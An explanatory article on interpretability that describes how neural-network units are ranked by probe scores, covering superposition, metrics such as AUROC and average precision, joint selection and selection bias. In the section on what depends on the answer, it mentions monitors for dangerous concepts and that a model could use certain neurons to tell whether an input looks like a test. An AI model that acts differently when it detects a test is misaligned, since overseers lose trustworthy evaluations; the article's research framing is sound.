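# Are concepts concentrated in a few units or spread across many? Reading ranked probe scores

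## What a ranking of units by probe score is and what it is meant to show

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an output. Interpretability researchers study what these numbers represent, and they often want to know where in the lists a given property of the input appears. One common method is to score each number in a layer separately by how well it predicts the property, then show the ten with the highest scores.

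A researcher might run several thousand passages of text, half of them French, through a language model and record the activations in one layer of, say, 8,000 neurons. The researcher averages each neuron's activation over each passage, then scores how well each neuron, by itself, separates the French passages from the rest. Sorted from highest to lowest, the 8,000 scores might begin 0.99, 0.93, 0.91 and reach 0.85 in tenth place. Readers can go wrong in several ways if they take this list, as is natural, to describe how the model stores French, with one excellent neuron and some middling ones.

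*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) ran searches of this kind for more than 100 properties in seven language models, the largest with about 524,000 neurons. One property was whether text is in French, and the search found single neurons that activate almost only on French text.

### Units, probes and scores

A unit is one coordinate of a model's activations. In a transformer, the architecture of current language models, some units are neurons, which sit inside the MLP blocks. An MLP block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. A neuron is one of that function's outputs. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Other units are dimensions of the residual stream, the running sum that every layer adds its output to and every later layer reads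 from. A latent is a unit of a sparse autoencoder, a second model that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions.

Here, a concept is a property of the input for which labelled examples exist, such as being written in French. This excludes properties that nobody has labelled, even if the model represents them. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the concept from activations, and a k-sparse probe is a linear probe that uses at most k units. Single-unit scores are the case k = 1.

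One widely used score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random positive example gets a higher value than a random negative one, with a tie counted as half. Suppose a neuron has activations of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3 on three French passages and 0.9, 0.2 and 0.0 on three English ones. The French passage has the higher activation in eight of the nine French–English pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.9, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. For a neuron with no connection to French, the French passage would have the higher activation in about half the pairs, giving an AUROC near 0.5.

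F1, which Gurnee and colleagues use, also needs a threshold. If the researcher labels a passage French whenever the same neuron exceeds 1.0, the rule flags two passages, both French, so precision (the share of flagged passages that are French) is 1. Recall (the share of French passages that are flagged) is 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.80 here. With the threshold at 0.25, the rule flags all three French passages and one English one, and F1 rises to 0.86. The AUROC is 0.89 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

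### Why single neurons might mean anything

Scoring units one at a time presupposes that single units are worth looking at, and for some units there is little reason to think so. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a model's word embeddings are multiplied by a random invertible matrix, and the weights that read them are multiplied by the inverse. The model's outputs stay exactly the same, but every coordinate now stands for something else. Since nothing in the architecture favors the old coordinates over the new ones, there is no reason to expect a concept to line up with any of them. The same is true of coordinates in the residual stream.

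Neurons are a less arbitrary choice of unit, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. In a layer of two neurons, ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees first, the same point becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The rotated layer computes a different function, so the original axes are special. Elhage and colleagues call these axes a privileged basis, which makes features more likely to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

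Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the incentive has any effect in real models. They probed for compound words such as "social security", first with individual neurons and then with random combinations of neurons, which they produced by multiplying the activations by a random matrix. The fifty best neurons predicted the compound words better than the fifty best random combinations, so the neuron basis is somewhat meaningful. In the residual stream, by contrast, a ranking with no outstanding unit may reflect only the choice of axes, because a concept could lie along a single direction and still involve hundreds of coordinates.

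### Concentrated, redundant, or spread in parts

The ranking is meant to help distinguish three ways a layer can hold information about a concept. The concept is concentrated if one or a few units carry nearly all of the layer's information about it. It is redundant if several units carry the same information about it. It is spread in parts if many units each carry different information about it and predict it well only when combined.

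A probe that reads several units at once can distinguish redundant units from units that each represent part of a concept, but a ranking of single-unit scores may not. If ten neurons are near copies of one French detector, each may score 0.95, and a probe on all ten will do hardly better than a probe on one. By contrast, Gurnee and colleagues describe the concept "living female soccer player", which a model might represent with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer players. Suppose a data set contains every combination of the three properties in equal numbers, so that one person in eight fits. The neuron for women fires on everybody who fits and on three times as many people who do not. Its precision is 1/4, its recall 1, its F1 0.40 and its AUROC 0.79. The neurons for "living" and "soccer player" get the same scores, but a probe that reads all three makes no mistakes.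 The ranking would show an AUROC of 0.79 three times, just as it would for three copies of a single mediocre detector.

### How many concepts share a unit

How many units serve one concept is a separate question from how many concepts share one unit. A ranking for French can help answer only the first question, because its labels cover only French. Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it activates for exactly one concept and polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated ones. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with 100 neurons, each representing one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Every concept in that model is concentrated in a single neuron, but every neuron is polysemantic. When they probed for compound words, they found many neurons that distinguished one phrase almost perfectly from the others in the probing data, but in a much larger body of text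 the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units, so not every concept can have its own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the conditions under which concepts can share neurons: there are far more concepts than neurons, but far fewer concepts are active at any moment than there are neurons. Geometry also helps, because although a space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

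Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions, with a ReLU at the output. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and left out the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also registers at cos 72° = 0.31 of its strength along each neighbour's direction. The ReLU can filter out much of this interference as long as neighbours are seldom active together. An axis drawn through one corner picks up 1.00 from that feature, 0.31 from two others and −0.81 from the remaining two, so a researcher who inspected only that coordinate would find a unit that responds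 to all five features.

Elhage and colleagues stress that it is uncertain how far this carries over to large models, but it does suggest where to expect clean neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. French is a frequent feature, and Gurnee and colleagues guessed in advance that such broad properties of a text would justify a dedicated neuron. The case seems weaker for safety-critical concepts, because training rewards a model for predicting text, and a concept that matters greatly to the people overseeing the model may still be rare in the data and of little use for prediction.

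### The older debate in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued since the 1960s about whether concepts are concentrated in a few cells or spread across many. *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2018) traces the term "grandmother cell" to a joke Jerry Lettvin told around 1969 about a neurosurgeon who deleted concepts from patients' memories by destroying the cells for them. Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea two years earlier.

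*Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) defines a local code as one in which a single neuron's activity above some threshold indicates one entity and nothing else. Sparse coding uses a small subset of neurons for each entity, and population coding uses the responses of a whole region. Gurnee and colleagues liken local codes to monosemantic neurons, sparse codes to superposition, and population codes to concepts that take a full layer to represent.

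The best-known evidence for something like a local code comes from epilepsy patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. Experimenters show the patient about 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and relatives, six times each, and note which neurons respond to which picture. They then test those neurons with further pictures. One neuron responded to seven different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston.

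A cell that responds strongly to one person may also respond to others. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston neuron also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow, and that it did not respond when Aniston stood next to Brad Pitt. The bigger problem is that experiments use too few pictures to show everything a cell responds to. Magyar and Collins fitted a statistical model to recordings from the hippocampus and estimated that 7% of cells respond to 2.6% of stimuli and the other 93% to only 0.1%. A cell that responds to 2.6% of all stimuli has about a 19% chance of responding to exactly one picture in a set of 100, and it would then appear to respond to only one thing. Even a cell that responds to 0.1% of stimuli would respond to around ten things if the patient knows 10,000. A direct test would have to cover a large fraction of everything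 the patient knows, which Magyar and Collins consider far beyond current experiments. Gorban and colleagues report that the field now thinks concepts are coded sparsely, but not by single cells.

A language model is much easier to test than a patient, since researchers can run it on billions of words, but even that leaves doubt about whether a unit responds to only one concept. Gurnee and colleagues call it extremely difficult to prove that their French neuron is monosemantic. It also fires on French names in text that is not French, and researchers would miss its response to any concept too rare to appear in the sample. Knauer and Rodner (*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, 2026) searched TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, for units that respond to a single diagnostic code in hospital records. The most selective unit scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 means an exclusive response,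 and they concluded that they had found no grandmother cell. Their measure also tends to rise as the list of concepts gets shorter, which is the same problem as with the 100 pictures.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known early claim that a single unit in a language model represents a concept comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network, which reads text in sequence and carries a running state, to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The state had 4,096 units, and the training used no sentiment labels. When they later fitted classifiers to the units, they found that a threshold on one unit could sort IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. They took this to suggest that the model keeps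 almost all its information about sentiment in one number. They also fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote reviews, and most of the reviews had the matching sentiment.

The two accuracies don't establish the "almost all" claim. The difference of 0.58 points shows that the other units add little to the sentiment unit, but they could still hold much of the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked this by training classifiers with the unit, without it, and on it alone, using the weights that Radford and colleagues had released.

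| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment unit, the best single unit, never lowers accuracy by a full point on any dataset, and on the Stanford data it raises accuracy slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also found other single units that rivalled it. They trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most did better than the sentiment unit on its own.

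They conclude that the unit does not contain all or most of what is needed to detect sentiment. Denying "most" seems too strong to me, because this one unit out of 4,096 scores within a point of the full set on IMDB and within about three points elsewhere.

The table shows that the information is not only in that unit, because the classifier also works without it, even though the unit alone is nearly enough for the classification. The unit was removed from the classifier's inputs and not from the running network, so the table doesn't show how the network itself would perform without it.

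### What depends on the answer

Suppose a developer wants an alarm that goes off whenever a model represents some dangerous concept. If the concept is concentrated in a monosemantic neuron, the alarm only needs to read that neuron. If parts of the concept are spread across many units, an alarm on the top-ranked unit will miss cases that a probe on many units would catch. If that unit is also polysemantic, the alarm will go off for unrelated text too. Gurnee and colleagues say their main motivation is AI safety. Some of the neurons they found indicate which collection of documents a text came from, and they point out that a model could use such neurons to detect whether an input resembles its training data or a test.

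Having several copies of a concept helps a monitor, which can read any of them, but it can make the concept harder to remove by editing. Deleting the highest-ranking unit may leave the other copies intact. If that unit is polysemantic, deleting it also damages whatever else relied on it.

Both difficulties also affect explanations of a model's decisions. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that code for a person's gender, and suggest that ethicists and legal scholars study how such neurons affect a model's predictions. An auditor who found that one of these neurons had no effect on a decision could not yet conclude that gender played no part, because the model might have used information about gender from other units.

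## Scoring and ranking the units

The ten units on the list and their order depend partly on decisions the researcher makes before seeing any results. The first is which examples to use, which matters because a score shows only that a unit separates the positive examples from the particular negative examples in the data.

### Choosing the labelled examples

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the concept "politician". If the data consist only of people's names, some of them politicians', a neuron that responds to anything political, including the phrase "The Democratic Party", will score as well as a neuron for politicians. If the negatives are random tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), few will be part of a person's name, so a neuron that responds to all people will score nearly as well. To tell the three neurons apart, the negatives must include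 both people who aren't politicians and political text that names nobody.

For compound words, Gurnee and colleagues used near misses as negative examples. For each phrase they took 2,000 short sequences that end in the phrase, 4,000 that end in its first word followed by something else, and 4,000 that end in its second word preceded by something else. A neuron that detects only "social" or only "security" scores poorly on this data. But hardly any of the negatives are unrelated phrases, so the data could not be used to show that many of the best neurons were polysemantic.

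Another weakness of random negatives is that near misses may be too rare to appear in the sample. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the titles of scientific papers and found one with an F1 above 0.95 against random other tokens. When they counted everything that activated it, paper titles accounted for less than half. The rest were section titles, which make up so little of a paper that a random sample contains almost none.

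The researcher also has to decide where in the text to read the unit, since it has a separate activation at every token. For a two-word phrase the last token is the natural choice, because by then the model has read both words. For facts about people, Gurnee and colleagues read only the surname, since a first name often gives away a person's gender. French is a property of a whole passage, so there they averaged over all the tokens. (Taking the maximum is another option.)

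Averaging a neuron's activations over a passage hides which tokens it responds to. Suppose a fifth of the tokens in French text are nouns. A neuron with an activation of 4.0 on every French noun and zero elsewhere averages 0.8 over a French passage, and so does a neuron with an activation of 0.8 on every French token and zero on other languages. Both get a perfect AUROC of 1 when passages are scored. Scoring single tokens separates them. The noun neuron's AUROC falls to 0.60 because its activation is zero on 80% of French tokens, the same as on tokens in other languages, while the other neuron's AUROC stays at 1.

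### What each score measures

The simplest score is the difference of class means, the average activation on positives minus the average on negatives. The neuron from the earlier example, with activations of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3 on French passages and 0.9, 0.2 and 0.0 on English ones, has means of 1.27 and 0.37, a difference of 0.90. Dividing by the standard deviation within the classes, here 0.72, gives the separation d′ = 1.24, which is high only when the means are far apart relative to the variation within the classes. Some researchers instead use the F-statistic, the ratio of the variance between classes to the variance within them. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, it equals d′² × n₊n₋ / (n₊ + n₋), so on a given data set it ranks units in the same order as the absolute value of d′.

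The AUROC ignores distances and uses only the order of the activations. To compute it quickly, sort all the examples by activation, number them from the lowest up, and add the ranks of the positives to get R. Then

U = R − n₊(n₊ + 1)/2 and AUROC = U / (n₊n₋).

U, the Mann–Whitney statistic, counts the pairs in which the positive example has the higher activation. In the example, the French passages have ranks 3, 5 and 6, so R = 14, U = 8 and the AUROC is 8/9, as before. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, the AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a d′ of 2 to 0.92. Neurons that are at or near zero on most inputs don't fit this assumption well, so the conversion is only a guide.

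Average precision also depends only on the order, but it puts most weight on the top of it. Sort the examples from the highest activation down, note the precision at each positive, and take the mean:

AP = (1/n₊) × the sum, over all positives, of the precision at that positive's place in the list.

In the example, the French passages come first, second and fourth, with precisions of 1, 1 and 3/4, so the average precision is 0.92. Ordering the passages at random would score roughly the share of positives in the data, rather than 0.5, and a change in that share can reverse the ranking of two neurons. This can happen with a narrow neuron that fires on 30% of positives and no negatives, and a broad one that fires on every positive and, just as strongly, on 20% of negatives.

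| | AUROC | Average precision, half the examples positive | Average precision, 1 in 100 positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow neuron | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Broad neuron | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

The broad neuron ranks first by AUROC whatever the share of positives. It also ranks first by average precision when the classes are equal in size, but when the concept is rare, the narrow neuron scores far higher because nearly everything that activates the broad one is a false positive. The last column is the relevant one for a monitor meant to detect something rare.

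Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, ranked neurons by average precision to find those that respond to one of the "Big Five" personality traits. They measured each neuron's value before its nonlinearity, at the final token of each item in a 60-item personality questionnaire with twelve items per trait. Their main model, Llama 3 8B, has several hundred thousand neurons, so with only twelve positive examples per trait, some neurons will score well by luck.

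Mutual information measures how much knowing the activation A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H is entropy in bits. With equal classes H(Y) is 1, so a perfect unit scores 1 and an irrelevant one 0. Mutual information can be high even if the activations are neither higher nor lower on positives overall. A residual-stream dimension that is always 0 on French text and either −1 or +1, equally often, on everything else would score a full bit, with a mean difference of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. A linear probe could do nothing with that dimension. Mutual information is also harder to estimate than the other scores, because the researcher has to approximate a continuous distribution from a finite sample.

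Finally, a researcher can fit a logistic probe to one unit, with a weight w and a constant b:

p(concept | a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(wa + b)).

A probe fitted to a single unit ranks the examples in the same order as the unit's activations, or in reverse if the weight w is negative. Its AUROC is therefore the unit's own AUROC or one minus it. Fitting adds only a direction and a threshold, which the researcher can use to compute accuracy or F1. Gurnee and colleagues select neurons by several rules, then fit a logistic probe to the selected neurons and report its F1. A list sorted by one measure may not be in order by another, so a published ranking should name both the selection rule and the reported score.

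### Units that go quiet

Some units have lower activations when the concept is present. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.04 for French predicts it as well as one with 0.96, provided the probe treats low values as French. An undirected score, such as the absolute mean difference, the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, mutual information or a logistic probe's F1, ranks such a neuron near the top. A directed score, such as plain AUROC or average precision, ranks it near the bottom.

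Many of these units respond to something in the negatives. If the data are half French and half English, a neuron that fires on all English text and nothing else has an AUROC of 0 for French and an undirected score of 1. If the negatives instead come equally from English and seven other languages, the neuron can't distinguish French from those seven, and its undirected score drops to 0.56. More varied negatives therefore remove many of the quiet units that an undirected score would otherwise include.

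Papers are not always clear about which kind of score they use. Gurnee and colleagues describe the absolute mean difference in their main text but give a signed formula in their appendix. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, define a concept neuron as one that activates strongly on tokens associated with the concept, but they rank neurons by absolute mean difference. When the concept is location, a neuron that is much less active on place names than on other tokens can rank as high as one that is much more active on them. They prune the top-ranked half of the model's neurons to remove the concept, so some of the pruned neurons may not fit their definition.

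### Ranking units one by one or together

Every score so far rates each unit independently of the others. The alternative is to look for the best set of k units and read them with one probe. Trying every set is infeasible because there are about 3 × 10³² ways to choose ten neurons from 8,000. The general problem is also NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, so researchers use shortcuts.

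One way to rank the units is to train a linear probe on all of them with a penalty on large weights, then sort them by the size of their weights. An L1 penalty adds λ₁ × Σ|wⱼ| to the probe's loss, which drives many weights to exactly zero. An L2 penalty adds λ₂ × Σwⱼ², which shrinks weights without removing them. An elastic-net probe uses both. In adaptive thresholding, Gurnee and colleagues train an elastic-net probe, keep the neurons with the largest weights, retrain on those alone, and repeat until one neuron is left.

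Their other method, optimal sparse probing, trains a classifier with at most k nonzero weights and can prove that no other set of k neurons gives a lower loss on the training examples. To keep the search feasible, Gurnee and colleagues ran it only on the fifty neurons with the largest mean difference in a layer, so a proof doesn't cover the rest of the layer. The search also often hit their one-minute limit before completing a proof.

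Greedy selection starts with the best single unit, then repeatedly adds the unit that most improves the probe. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) point out that choosing 50 of the 768 dimensions in a layer of BERT, an early transformer, would mean training around 38,400 probes. They avoid this by fitting a normal distribution to the activations for each label, for instance one for past tense and one for present. Each distribution has a mean vector and a covariance matrix, and the entries for any subset of dimensions give the distribution for that subset. A single fit therefore provides a probe for every subset. At each step, they add the dimension that most raises the log-likelihood of the correct labels on validation data.

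The Gaussian probe depends on activations being roughly normal. Adding a dimension can never reduce the true mutual information with the label, but *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) found that the probe's estimates do fall, sometimes below zero, because the normal distribution fits some dimensions badly. The paper instead proposes training one probe on randomly sampled subsets of dimensions, so that it learns to work with any subset. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022) uses a probe of this type and then picks the dimensions greedily.

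All joint methods treat duplicates differently from a one-by-one ranking. Suppose neurons A and B are exact copies with a d′ of 2, and neuron C has a d′ of 1 with independent noise. Scored one by one, A and B each have an AUROC of 0.92 and C has 0.76, so C ranks last. Adding B to A provides no new information, so the AUROC stays at 0.92. Adding C to A raises the combined d′ to √(2² + 1²) = 2.24 and the AUROC to 0.94. A greedy search therefore picks A and C and leaves out B.

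When neurons are copies of one another, the probe's penalty affects how weight is divided among them. An L1 penalty is the same however two copies split a weight, so a slight advantage in the data can give one copy all of the weight and the other none. An L2 penalty is lowest when the copies share the weight equally. If ten copies share a weight of 2, each gets 0.2, and all ten rank below a less informative neuron with a weight of 0.5.

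A joint search can also pick a unit that predicts nothing alone. If neuron A responds to French but also rises with passage length, and neuron D responds only to length, D has an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting French, but subtracting the right multiple of D from A gives a better French detector than A alone.

A one-by-one top ten lists the units that are the best detectors on their own, while a joint top ten lists units that make a good detector together. If a researcher selects ten units jointly and then plots their single-unit scores, a steep fall after the first may only mean that the selection left out units that duplicate it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that sparse probing can miss important neurons for this reason, and recommend removing the chosen neurons and searching again.

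They also compared several methods, averaging over models and concepts and taking the best layer for each.

| Method of selection | F1 with one neuron | F1 with eight neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 probe weights | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

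The joint methods have no advantage when choosing one neuron, but they gain between one and two points when choosing eight. The comparison favors the mean difference, though, because every method could choose only from neurons with a large mean difference (the top 1,024 in each layer, or the top 50 for optimal sparse probing). This excluded neurons with high mutual information but a small mean difference.

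### The effect of scale

Some units' activations vary much more than others', and some scores can rank a unit highly just because it varies a lot. Suppose neuron A averages 10 on French text and 9 on other text, with a standard deviation of 5, and neuron B averages 0.5 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean difference ranks A first, by 1.0 to 0.4. But A's d′ is only 0.2, while B's is 4. If the activations are normally distributed, A's AUROC is 0.56, barely better than chance, and B's is 0.998, almost perfect.

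The scale of a ReLU neuron's activations is arbitrary. Doubling the neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles its activations, and halving its outgoing weights keeps the model's outputs the same. This rescaling doubles the neuron's mean difference but leaves its AUROC, d′ and mutual information unchanged.

Ranking by probe weight errs in the opposite direction. It overrates neurons with small activations, because they need larger weights to have the same effect on the probe's output. A penalty on large weights counteracts this, and may exclude such a neuron because the weight it needs would add too much to the penalty. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspected that rankings by weight are less robust than rankings by performance because weights are sensitive to variance, to correlations between units and to the penalty. The usual remedy is to divide each unit's activations by their standard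 deviation before computing mean differences or fitting a probe. This makes scales comparable but doesn't stop the probe from splitting weight among duplicate units.

### Separating the ranking from the probe

Researchers commonly test a ranking by training a probe on its top k units and reporting the probe's accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, since a good probe can compensate for a poor ranking.

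They studied 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, number and gender, in nine languages and three layers of multilingual BERT, 156 combinations in all. What they call neurons are the 768 coordinates of a layer's output, which are residual-stream dimensions and not MLP neurons. They compared three rankings:

- Linear trains a linear probe on all the dimensions and ranks them by average absolute weight.
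- Gaussian is the greedy method of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues.
- Probeless, their own method, adds up the absolute differences between the mean activations for every pair of labels. With two labels it is the absolute mean difference.

They tested both a linear and a Gaussian probe on seven orders: each ranking from the top down, each ranking from the bottom up, and a random order. If accuracy measured the quality of a ranking, any probe with a good ranking should beat any probe with a bad one. That held in slightly less than half of the 156 cases. In some of the others, the Gaussian probe did better with random or even the worst-ranked dimensions than the linear probe did with its own best dimensions. In the rest, the linear probe had the same kind of advantage.

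The Gaussian probe succeeded partly by memorizing words. Antverg and Belinkov gave each word type a random label and trained the probes to predict it, which they could do only by memorization. The gap between accuracy on the real task and on the random-label task was smaller for the Gaussian probe. It failed where few of the informative dimensions were normally distributed.

A fair comparison of rankings uses the same probe for each. All three rankings are better than chance, since each probe was usually more accurate with a ranking's top dimensions than with random ones, and least accurate with the bottom ones. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of dimensions, but better with its own for larger sets. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than both.

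Antverg and Belinkov then tested whether the model uses the highest-ranked dimensions by changing them and checking which word the model produced in place of the one it had read. Setting dimensions to zero had little effect. With any of the rankings, they could zero about 400 dimensions in layer 2, and 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the output. They had more success with what they call translation, which shifts each selected dimension from its mean for one label toward its mean for another, with larger steps for higher-ranked dimensions. A successful tense shift changes only the tense, turning "makes" into "made" rather than "prepared".

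In layer 2, translating the 50 dimensions that Probeless ranked highest for Spanish gender produced the right word with the wrong gender 37% of the time, while setting the same 50 to zero never did. Although Probeless was the weakest ranking for probes, it usually did best in these interventions and needed fewer dimensions. For Spanish number in layer 12, it reached 40% with 80 dimensions, while Linear reached 23% with 150 and Gaussian reached 16% with 140. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that encoded information (what a probe can extract) overlaps with used information (what affects the model's output) but is not the same.

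The conclusion is sound, but the test is probably biased in favor of Probeless. Translation moves each dimension in proportion to the difference between its class means, and Probeless chooses the dimensions where that difference is largest, so translation moves its top 50 further than it would move any other 50. Larger changes should cause more errors of every kind, and Probeless also caused more unrelated errors than the other rankings. In a second multilingual model, XLM-R, Linear did about as well as Probeless. The experiment with zeroed dimensions doesn't have this bias, but its result has two possible explanations. The model may not use the removed dimensions, or it may recover the same information from those that remain.

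### How far the methods agree

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, measured how often ranking methods pick the same units, rather than using probes to judge the rankings. Their reason was similar to Antverg and Belinkov's, because they found that a classifier can do well even on randomly chosen units. With 100 random dimensions of BERT, it predicted parts of speech with 92% accuracy, compared with 95 to 98% for selected ones. They compared Probeless, the Gaussian method, the weights of L1, L2 and elastic-net probes, and IoU (intersection over union). IoU takes the tokens on which a unit exceeds a threshold and the tokens that have the concept, then divides the number in both sets by the number in at least one. At a given threshold, it ranks units in the same order as F1.

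The abstract's figure of over 60% overlap in top neurons applies only to the closest pairs of methods. In BERT, over lists of 10 to 50 units, Probeless and the elastic-net probe shared up to 66% of their units. The elastic-net and L1 probes shared up to 64%, which is less surprising because one is a variant of the other. Probeless and L1 reached 55%, so ranking units one by one and ranking them jointly can still produce lists that overlap considerably. The L2 probe never shared more than 29% with any other method. IoU and Probeless never shared more than 30% with each other, although both work directly from activations. The Gaussian method did not agree substantially with any of the others. For comparison, two random lists shared under 3%.

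Fan and colleagues treat agreement between methods as a sign that a method is right, and Probeless scores highest on this measure. They acknowledge that similar methods can score higher than a better one that finds different units, because they agree with each other. Agreement may also reflect a shared sensitivity to scale, since Probeless and the penalized probes all tend to rank units with large activations higher unless the researcher standardizes the units first. Even with 66% agreement, two of the closest methods would disagree about three or four of their top ten units.

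## Choosing the best units and then reporting their scores

A researcher who sorts 8,000 units by score and then reports the top unit's score uses the same data both to choose the unit and to measure how good it is. A measured score is the unit's true score, which it would get on unlimited examples, plus an error that depends on which examples are in the data. Units with positive errors tend to rank higher, so the top unit's measured score is on average higher than its true score. This excess is called selection bias.

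### The best of 10,000 useless units

The bias is easiest to calculate for units that have no connection to the concept. Each has a true AUROC of 0.5. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, its measured AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

σ = √((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊n₋)).

With 50 positives and 50 negatives, σ is 0.058, so a single useless unit will rarely score above 0.62. The highest of K independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, κ standard deviations above the mean, where κ is 1.54 for K = 10, 3.24 for K = 1,000 and 3.85 for K = 10,000. The best of 10,000 useless units should therefore score about 0.5 + 3.85 × 0.058 = 0.72, and the tenth best, at 3.10 standard deviations above the mean, should score about 0.68.

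| Useless units | Best, 50 of each class | Tenth, 50 of each class | Best, 1,000 of each class | Tenth, 1,000 of each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 100,000 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

With 50 examples of each class, searching ten times as many units raises the best score by only about 0.03. The number of examples matters much more, but σ shrinks only with its square root, so halving the bias takes four times as many examples.

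With 50 examples of each class, the ranking for 10,000 useless units would begin 0.72, 0.71, 0.70 and reach 0.68 in tenth place. The largest drop comes after the first unit, because extreme values are spaced further apart. This curve could be mistaken for the ranking of a concept with one fairly good unit and several weaker ones.

Textbooks often replace κ with √(2 ln K). Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that this holds only for large K, since with four candidates it gives 1.67 instead of the correct 1.03. At 10,000 candidates it gives 4.29, which is still too high and would put the best useless unit at 0.75.

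Very small data sets can produce spectacular scores. With 12 positives and 48 negatives, as in Harada and Hamada's questionnaire, σ is 0.094, and the best of several hundred thousand independent useless neurons should have an AUROC of around 0.9. (Average precision, which they used, has a different scale.)

### When the units do carry signal

Selection also distorts the scores of good units. Suppose two neurons both have a true AUROC of 0.84 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.04, which is about right for 50 examples of each class. The expected gap between the higher and the lower measured score is

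2σ/√π = 2 × 0.04 / 1.77 = 0.045.

The higher-scoring neuron will average 0.863 and the lower-scoring one 0.817, though the two are equally good. If ten equally good neurons were far ahead of the rest of the layer, their measured scores would range on average from 0.90 down to 0.78. The highest score would be 0.06 too high and the lowest 0.06 too low.

The bias at a given rank depends on what else is in the layer. If one neuron detects French almost perfectly and the other 9,999 are useless, the top three scores will be about 0.99, 0.72 and 0.71. The top score is nearly correct because luck could not have put another neuron above it. The second is 0.22 higher than its true value of 0.50. A reader might conclude that a few other neurons weakly detect French, when their scores are above 0.50 only by chance.

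Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the bias at each rank on public leaderboards, which rank language models by their scores on a set of tasks. They split each of 14 benchmarks in half at random, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other, and repeated this 200 times. The average error was 2.38 percentage points for the top model's score and 1.43, 1.34, 1.10 and 1.23 points for ranks two to five. On a simulated leaderboard where they knew every model's true score, the top five scores were too high by 1.41, 0.80, 0.66, 0.98 and 0.96 points. In both cases the bias was largest for the top model but still present at fifth place.

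The order is unreliable too. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first. When Xu and colleagues resampled the tasks, each of the two ranked between first and sixth in 80% of the resamples.

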